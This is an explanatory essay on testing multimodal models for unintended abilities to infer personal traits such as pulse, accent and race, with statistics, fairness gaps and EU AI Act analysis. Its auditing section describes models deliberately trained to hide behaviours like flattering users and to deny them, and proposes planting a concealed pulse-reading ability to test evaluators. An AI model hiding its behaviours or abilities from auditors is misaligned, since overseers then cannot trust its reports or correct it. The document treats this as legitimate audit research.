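The measured error also depends on how it is averaged. In the preprint, the dark-skinned group's error was 6.12% when every reading counted equally and 7.84% when every person did. People whose videos produced many valid readings count for more in the first figure, and they probably also had the clearest signals. An average of signed errors is even less informative, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. For *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods*, Dasari, Prakash and colleagues (2021) filmed 140 people in India and Sierra Leone with an ordinary phone.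 The estimates differed from a contact sensor by only about 1 beat per minute on average, but they varied by about 11.

### What a gap means for an unwanted ability

In a health app, people want accurate readings, so a group with higher error rates gets worse service. When the people on screen haven't agreed to a reading, higher error rates partly protect them from exposure but make false conclusions about them more likely.

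Suppose an employer flags every applicant whose estimated pulse in a video interview is above 100 beats per minute. The system's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true pulse, with a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute for one group and 20 for another.

| True pulse | Chance of a flag, standard deviation of 10 | Chance of a flag, standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 84% | 69% |
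| 75 | 0.6% | 11% |

Applicants in the second group are somewhat less likely than those in the first to have a fast pulse exposed. But if their pulse is normal, they are about 17 times as likely to be falsely flagged as having a fast one.

Abstaining when the signal is weak would prevent many of these false flags, if the employer does not treat a missing reading as suspicious. A general model might output a number anyway.

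Low coverage also protects people less when there are many recordings. If a system can read 25% of a person's clips, and each clip succeeds or fails independently, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one reading from ten clips. In practice the chance would be lower, because clips from the same room and phone tend to fail together. But Google's system collected hundreds of clips a day, and a long video call could also provide many short clips.

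If a model reads the pulses of light-skinned people well and those of dark-skinned people hardly at all, an average over both groups could make the ability look negligible. An evaluator measuring how much a model can expose should therefore look at the group it reads best. The risk of false conclusions depends more on the group it reads worst. Training the model on more dark-skinned faces would reduce false flags, but it would also expose more people. Removing the pulse signal from the model's input would prevent both the false flags and the exposure.

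### Voices and places

A model that detects nothing can still be much more accurate for some groups than others if it has a default answer. The speech models that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked to name accents nearly always answered "US English". If they gave that answer for 95% of speakers of every accent, they would be right about 95% of US speakers and at most 5% of everyone else. An evaluator who tested only US speakers might conclude that the models recognised accents very well. Models that assume an unknown author is white and male can produce the same kind of accuracy gap.

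Age estimates can be more accurate for people near the average, as pulse estimates are. If a voice model placed each speaker halfway between their true age and an average of 40, it would estimate a 30-year-old's age as 35 and an 80-year-old's as 60, which are errors of 5 and 20 years. Its average error would be low on a dataset of mostly young adults, despite the large errors for older speakers.

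Some differences in error arise during transcription, before a model infers anything about the speaker. LFM2-Audio, one of the speech models in the accent tests, made far more transcription errors for Eastern European speakers than for Southern British ones. If it inferred a speaker's occupation from what they said, it would often be relying on the wrong words.

A model's overall accuracy at locating photos depends on which places are in the test. For example, GPT-4o's high accuracy on street images from nine countries is little evidence of how well it can locate people who live elsewhere. A larger test can still have too few images per country to measure accuracy in each one. If the 500 scenes that Talreja and colleagues used were spread evenly over 50 countries, each country would have ten. A model that located nine of those ten correctly could have a true accuracy for that country anywhere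 from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### How many people a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 7.84 × (σ²(A) + σ²(B)) / δ²

people in each group. Here δ is the difference in average error, and σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the variances of individual people's errors in the two groups. The confidence intervals in Google's preprint suggest standard deviations of about 2.4 percentage points for light-skinned people and 5.4 for dark-skinned people. This gives the following group sizes:

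| True difference in error | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | About 270 |
| 2 points | About 70 |
| 5 points | About 11 |

Google's study had 37 people in each of these two groups, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points, which is close to the difference it found. A study with only 14 dark-skinned people would usually miss a difference of that size.

Tests often need larger groups when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. If a model names the accent correctly for 80% of speakers in one group and 70% in another, a test with one recording per person needs about 290 people per group to detect the difference. If the rates are 90% and 60%, it needs only about 30 per group.

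For comparing error between groups, adding people is more useful than adding clips of the same people. The 31 MMPD recordings that Mishra used show only one person of Fitzpatrick type III and one of type IV. The average errors were 5.5 and 10.2 beats respectively, but any difference between those two people or their recordings could explain the gap.

An evaluator also cannot reliably sort people into groups by how they look on video. Mishra found that ordinary video does not reveal a person's true skin tone, because exposure and white balance change how dark a face appears. A light-skinned person in a dim room could end up in the dark-skinned group, and any difference in error between the groups could then partly reflect lighting. Google's researchers measured skin colour with an instrument in the laboratory and asked participants in the daily-life study to match their own skin to the Monk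 scale.

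## Searching for unknown abilities before release

Every test described so far requires the evaluator to name an attribute and to know its true value for a group of people. The evaluator can do neither for an ability that nobody suspects. For example, radiologists generally believed that X-rays do not show a patient's race, so a panel of radiologists listing the risks of an X-ray model would probably have left race out. Evaluators can widen the search in several ways, but none of them can show that no unknown abilities remain.

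### What the sensor records

An evaluator can start from physics instead of from the model. For each kind of input, they write down which processes in a person's body or surroundings change the recording, and how fast. The frame rate then rules some of these out, because capturing a rhythm takes more than two frames per cycle. A list for a video call might begin like this:

| Process | Typical rate | What it changes | Frames per second needed |
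|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 9–24 per minute | Shoulders, chest, skin colour | More than 0.8 |
| Pulse | 40–180 per minute | Skin colour, tiny head movements | More than 6 |
| Resting tremor in Parkinson's disease | 4–6 per second | Hands, chin | More than 12 |

The soundtrack has a much higher limit. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second can carry any frequency below 8,000 Hz, so it can include coughs, breaths and often the hum of mains electricity. Forensic analysts compare small drifts in that hum with grid records to date a recording.

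A list like this covers only mechanisms that people already understand. It would have missed the ability to predict race from X-rays, because researchers could not fully explain which features the networks used, even after the networks had predicted it.

### Attributes from other fields

Specialists often study a signal long before general models can receive the relevant input. Engineers measured pulses from ordinary video in 2008, about 15 years before general models accepted video. An evaluator can therefore search the literature on faces, voices, gait and medical images for personal attributes that purpose-built systems predict. The papers often include labelled data and an accuracy to compare against. But that accuracy may depend on a shortcut, as it may for systems that predict sexual orientation from dating photos. The data may also be in the model's training set.

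Legal texts can also supply entries. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2025) mentions gait, keystrokes, eye tracking, heartbeats and odour as sources of biometric data.

A long list needs an order of priority. Tsaprazlis and colleagues sort attributes of images into four levels by asking these questions in turn:

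1. Does the attribute permanently belong to one person and identify them by itself, like a fingerprint?
2. Does somebody assign it to a person, like a name, or does it reveal something sensitive about them?
3. Can it help to identify or profile someone in combination with other details?
4. Is it generally harmless but private in some situations?

The first "yes" determines the level. Pregnancy, for example, gets a "no" and then a "yes", so it goes in the second-highest level. The questions can place an attribute that is not among the 22 in the researchers' dataset, but only after somebody has thought of it.

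### Features that a model learned by itself

Sparse autoencoders remove the need to name an attribute in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each embedding x as a combination of a few features from a long list:

f = ReLU(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = B·f + b

Here f gives the strength of each feature, ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and x̂ is the reconstructed embedding. Training adjusts A, B, b and c to minimise

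|x − x̂|² + λ·Σ|f|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to 0. An evaluator then looks at the images or sounds that activate each feature most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the image encoder DINOv3. They then checked whether the features matched the labelled classes of a separate photo collection, such as "person" and "toilet". By a fairly lenient standard, the basic version recovered 26% of the classes, compared with 8% or less for three older methods. A variant that learns general features before specific ones recovered 40%, so it still missed more than half of a set of ordinary visible things.

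They also used the method to look for differences between butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. They scored each feature as 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which is 1 if the feature separates the two subspecies perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. The highest-ranked features matched markings that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart, although the researchers had supplied only the subspecies' names. An evaluator could similarly compare videos of people with and without a diagnosis, and might find a visible sign that no doctor had described.

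With so many features, small groups would produce many false leads. Suppose none of the 16,384 features is related to the diagnosis, and each gives a different value for every person. With five people in each group, each feature would have a 2/252 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so we would expect about 130 features to do so. With ten people in each group, the expected number falls to about 0.2.

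A pulse would be especially easy to miss. DINOv3 processes single still images, which contain no rhythm. A video encoder could capture a pulse, but the autoencoder might discard it. The basic autoencoder left 17% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained, and the variant that recovered the most classes left 59%. If the pulse accounts for only 0.01% of the variation, giving it a feature would barely improve the autoencoder's reconstruction. Beattie and colleagues tested only whether the method could rediscover known things, and left finding unknown ones to future work.

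Results for sound are similarly mixed. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 6,144 features on every layer of the speech encoders Whisper and HuBERT. They found single features for laughter, whispering, sighs and sneezing, but no reliable one for breathing. Erasing a speaker's accent took about 2,000 features, so an evaluator inspecting them one at a time might never recognise that they encode accent.

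Naming the features automatically also lost information. A captioning model described the sounds that activated each feature, and a language model summarised the descriptions. This worked for ringing alarms and birdsong, but the method labelled a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on the random seed used in training. Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the features reappeared when they trained again with a different seed. In their detailed figures for HuBERT, 70% reappeared in the tenth layer and 51% in the twelfth, but only 7% in the first. An evaluator who trains a single autoencoder on an early layer would therefore miss most of what the method could find there.

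The evidence on full multimodal models is more limited. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson et al., 2025) describes exploratory experiments in which some features seemed to respond to both images and text. Such features would be easier to name, but face videos seldom come with text describing the person's pulse.

### Models that question other models

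A language model can also generate the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model generate tasks, write the code to score them and give them to a second model. Each time, the first model received a sample of earlier tasks and discarded proposals too similar to them. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. People judged 92% of the tasks to be clear and valid.

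About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o could do. This work used text tasks, where a program or another model can often check an answer. But no judge can tell from a video whether "her pulse is 72" is correct unless someone measured her pulse.

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to ask questions about images, rewarding it whenever the model under test answered wrongly. The trained questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that no other method had explored. An evaluator could look for hidden abilities by rewarding correct answers about people instead. Volunteers would fill in a long questionnaire about their health, habits and background, and the questioner would search for questions that the model answers better than a guess. This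 would detect only inferences about facts on the questionnaire, but it could cover hundreds of those facts without a separate test for each.

The best measure of how much such searches miss comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 text models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little. A tool could also reveal useful evidence without improving the agent's guesses, because the agent ignored the evidence or could not interpret it.

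The agent had an advantage in this test because it was told that each model had a hidden behaviour. A hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than a hidden behaviour, but a 42% miss rate is a good reason not to treat an audit that finds nothing as proof that a model has no hidden abilities. The background material that an auditor receives may also affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tests this for coding agents by giving automated auditors different resources, such as transcripts of the model's earlier behaviour, and finds that the results can depend on them.

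### "We tested and found nothing, so it is safe to release"

This argument needs at least five premises:

1. The evaluators tested every attribute that matters.
2. The test recordings contained those attributes, and the signal reached the model.
3. The tests would have detected the abilities if the model had them.
4. People will use the same system that the evaluators tested.
5. A model without an ability cannot cause harm by appearing to have it.

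Only the claim about the recordings is easy to check. Evaluators can run ordinary pulse-detection software on the frames the model receives. A wider search can support the claim that the evaluators tested everything that matters, but cannot prove it. The last premise is false because a model that cannot read a pulse may still state one, and an employer may believe it.

How much a negative result should reassure a developer depends on how often the test would detect a real ability. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has a certain ability, and that the test never gives false alarms. If it detects real abilities 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

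0.3 × 0.42 / (0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7) = 15%

With a detection rate of 95%, the chance would fall to 2%. Developers rarely know this rate, but they can estimate it by planting abilities. For example, they could train a copy of the model to read pulses and to deny that it can, then give that copy to evaluators who don't know which ability was planted.

### How many people a negative result needs

For a named attribute such as heart rate, statistics can show how weak an ability a test would miss. Suppose an evaluator compares the model's estimates with the true heart rates and wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent people needed is about

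n = (2.80 / atanh r)² + 3

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on scientific calculators. For r = 0.2, atanh r is 0.203, so n is 13.8² + 3, or about 194.

| True correlation | Variation in heart rate explained | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 783 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 29 |

With the 42 people in UBFC-rPPG, an evaluator can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.42 or more. If the evaluator uses most of them for training and tests on 12, the smallest correlation they can reliably detect rises to 0.73.

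More clips of the same people add little information. If each of the 42 people supplies ten clips, and clips of the same person have a correlation of 0.8, the 420 clips give about as much information as 51 independent ones.

A useful report would also give a confidence interval, because a study can find "no significant correlation" even when a real one exists. If the measured correlation is exactly 0, the 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.30 with 42 people and from −0.14 to 0.14 with 194.

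A correlation of 0.2 can matter even though an observer learns very little from one clip, because people appear in many recordings. If the errors are independent and a person's usual resting pulse stays the same, averaging the estimates from 50 clips would raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.82. Real errors tend to repeat in the same room and on the same camera, so the gain would be smaller. An evaluator can measure the actual gain by giving the model several recordings of each volunteer from different days.

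Testing many attributes also produces false alarms. With 40 attributes that the model cannot infer, a 5% significance level gives two false alarms on average. A stricter level prevents most of these, but raises the number of people needed to detect a correlation of 0.2 from 194 to about 406. Running a lenient first test and repeating any positive results on new people usually requires fewer people. Testing can also miss real abilities. If a model has ten weak abilities and each is tested independently with an 80% chance of detection, the evaluator will find all ten only about 11% of the time.

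If a model writes 300 meeting summaries and none includes an unrequested remark about anyone's health, the true rate of such remarks could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries. At a million summaries a day, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 such remarks daily.

### When a negative result expires

A negative result applies to one system on one date. Later changes can make it obsolete even if the evaluators did everything right.

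| Later change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The frame rate rises from 1 to 10 per second | The full rhythm of the pulse reaches the model for the first time | Every test |
| The developer adds a code tool | A program can read the original file | Direct questions with the tool on |
| A new language model uses the same image encoder | It may be able to put into words what the old one could not | Direct questions, and probes of the language model |
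| The product gains access to old recordings | Many weak readings can add up to a good one | Tests with several clips per person |
| Someone trains a published model on labelled faces | Training may bring out the ability or create it | Nothing, because the developer no longer controls the model |

A change in frame rate is especially easy to overlook because it can be a single setting. A developer who might raise the rate later should test at the higher rate from the start. For a model with public weights, the developer has to estimate the effect of further training before release, because the model can't be withdrawn afterward.

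### A procedure for the pulse

An evaluator could combine the tests from the earlier sections by filming 210 new volunteers, 70 in each of three skin-tone groups, at rest and after exercise, with a chest strap for comparison. That is more than the 194 needed to detect a correlation of 0.2. If the model's errors vary as much as those of Google's phone system, 70 people per group would also be enough to detect a 2-point difference in percentage error between light and dark skin.

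| Step | What a positive result justifies reporting | What a negative result justifies reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run pulse software on the frames as the model receives them | The pulse reaches the model in this share of clips | These methods found no pulse at this frame rate and compression |
| 2. Train probes on each layer | The model encodes heart rate, or something that varies with it, with this correlation for new people | These probes found no correlation above this limit |
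| 3. Ask the model, with tools off and on | Users can obtain the pulse with this much help, this error and this coverage | These prompts and tools did not obtain it |
| 4. Train the model on labelled clips | This many labelled people were enough to obtain the pulse | Training on this many people was not enough |
| 5. Edit the pulse and give the model an unrelated task | A faster pulse changes the output by this much | Any effect on this task is smaller than this limit |
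| 6. Compare skin-tone groups | Error and coverage differ by this much | Any difference is smaller than this limit |
| 7. Search for other attributes | The model can also infer these attributes | The search found nothing else, and it found this share of the planted abilities |

If pulse software detects no pulse in step 1, even at the highest available frame rate, the evaluator can skip most of the later steps for that input. Step 3 is still worthwhile because a tool may open the original file and because the model may output a made-up pulse.

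Before seeing any results, the developer should decide which ones would delay the release. One reasonable rule would be to delay if the model, when asked casually, estimates pulse noticeably more accurately in any skin-tone group than guessing the same rate for everyone would. An ability that appears only after training on thousands of labelled faces might not justify delaying a closed model, since its users could not do that training.

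### What EU law asks

Two bans in the European Union's AI Act directly concern these inferences and took effect on 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

One ban covers AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The other covers systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The European Commission explains both in its guidelines, which are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Some of its examples are close to what a general multimodal model might do:

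| Use | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from voices and faces in a team's video calls | Banned |
| Inferring emotions during recruitment | Banned |
| Tracking the anger of call-centre employees by voice | Banned |
| Tracking the anger of the callers instead | Not banned |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | Not emotion recognition |
| Inferring emotions from written text alone | Outside the emotion ban |
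| Inferring sexual orientation from faces in users' photos to choose advertisements | Banned |

A pulse reading alone probably falls outside the emotion ban, because the Act does not treat physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. That changes if the model infers from the pulse that a job applicant is anxious. The Commission counts heartbeats as biometric data and writes that employers may not measure anxiety from stress levels unless the stress creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machines.

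The ban on biometric categorisation also has gaps. It does not mention health, age or income, and the Commission excludes from it sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as a cross or a scarf. The dispute over what the dating-photo classifier detected could therefore matter legally, because a system that infers sexual orientation from jaw shape would fall under the ban, but one that relies only on baseball caps might not.

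Both bans apply to general-purpose systems, and a free and open-source licence gives no exemption. However, an unused ability does not seem to break the bans automatically. The Commission expects providers not to sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. It also accepts that the provider of a general model that can recognise emotions may not know where customers will use it. Such a provider can exclude prohibited uses in its terms, give customers instructions, and act when it learns of misuse. But a footnote suggests that the ability to infer emotions may alone be enough for a system to meet one of the emotion ban's conditions when it goes on the market. It is therefore uncertain how far a provider must go to suppress a known ability.

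Developers can test for these abilities because the Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and data protection law applies throughout.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act in July 2026. Three of its changes matter here:

- **Sensitive data for bias tests.** Developers of any AI model may now process data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. This could support a comparison of errors between ethnic groups. It would probably not cover a search for unknown abilities, which is not a test for bias, so evaluators would need another legal basis, such as the volunteers' explicit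 consent. Other parties may not have access to the data, which makes it hard to share with outside evaluators.
- **Later rules for high-risk systems.** Emotion recognition that escapes the ban counts as high-risk. The detailed requirements for such systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- **A test based on capabilities.** New bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, they apply from 2 December 2026. Even a system built for another purpose breaks these bans if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its capabilities or design, without significant technical modification, and the safeguards are inadequate.

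The capability test is the closest the Act comes to a rule about unintended abilities, but it does not cover inferences about people. If it did, it would matter whether an ability could be found by prompting or only after further training. An ability found by asking the model a simple question would count as foreseeable and reproducible, while one that requires training on thousands of faces might count as the result of a significant modification.

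### Whether to publish what a search finds

An evaluator who discovers that a model can infer a sensitive attribute has to decide whom to tell. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published their study of sexual orientation and defended doing so as a warning, since companies and governments were already using software to detect people's intimate traits. The US gay-rights organisations GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called the study dangerous and flawed.

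The main argument for publishing is that the people at risk cannot otherwise protect themselves. Someone who knows a model can read a pulse can turn off the camera in an interview or object to the recording. Other developers can check their own models, regulators can ask questions, and independent researchers may discover that the result came from a shortcut. If developers publish only reassuring results, outsiders will get a false picture of what models can do.

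Critics answer that publication gives instructions to people who would misuse the ability. In computer security, researchers often tell the manufacturer first and publish once it has fixed the flaw. The developer of a closed model can similarly act before publication, for example by changing the frame rate or restricting a tool. But nobody can repair every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or remove the signal from every existing recording. Publicity may also encourage employers and governments to use an inference that hardly works. And a developer that expects fines or bad press may decide not to test for such abilities, particularly since documenting an ability makes its misuse easier to foresee.

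Evaluators can reduce these risks by publishing in stages. They could announce that the ability exists, how accurate it is and for whom, but share the exact prompts and any trained probes only with the developer and trusted researchers until there is a remedy. However, outsiders cannot fully check the result in the meantime.

Whether to publish a finding promptly or delay it depends largely on how much it would add to what attackers can already do. Reporting that a model can measure a person's pulse from video would add little, since free software has done this for years, so the case for publishing promptly is strong. The case would be weaker if a model could detect an undisclosed illness from an ordinary photograph and no other tool could. A delay would then give the developer time to act, but it should have a fixed end date, because the people in the photographs have no other way to learn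 about the risk.
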